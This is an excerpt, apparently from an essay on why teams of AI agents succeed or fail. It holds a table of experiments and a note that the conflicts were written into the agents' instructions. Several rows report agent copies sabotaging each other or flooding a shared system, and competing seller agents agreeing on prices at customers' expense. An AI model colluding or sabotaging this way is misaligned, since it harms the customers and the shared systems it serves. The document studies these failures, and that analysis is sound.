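| Copies follow a majority or reverse their usual preference | Information, weakly | The agents had no facts to check |
| Copies sabotage each other or flood a shared system | Conflicting aims | Each had its own assignment |
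| Competing sellers agree on prices | Escape, within the group | Customers pay for it |
| Older agent teams often fail | None clearly | The causes are mixed |
| Teams do badly at Minecraft planning | Information | Total computation was fixed |
| Teams do well at financial analysis and security searches | Escape | The work divides easily |
| Agents formalize Fermat's Last Theorem | Escape | A proof checker handles much of the coordination |
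| Teams build bad games | Information | The models also lacked taste |

In every row marked "conflicting aims", researchers wrote the conflict into the agents' instructions. None of these experiments trained the members of an organization together, so they can't show whether flawed rewards would have given the agents conflicting aims, or whether the agents would have learned to pass on a warning if credit assignment had been better.
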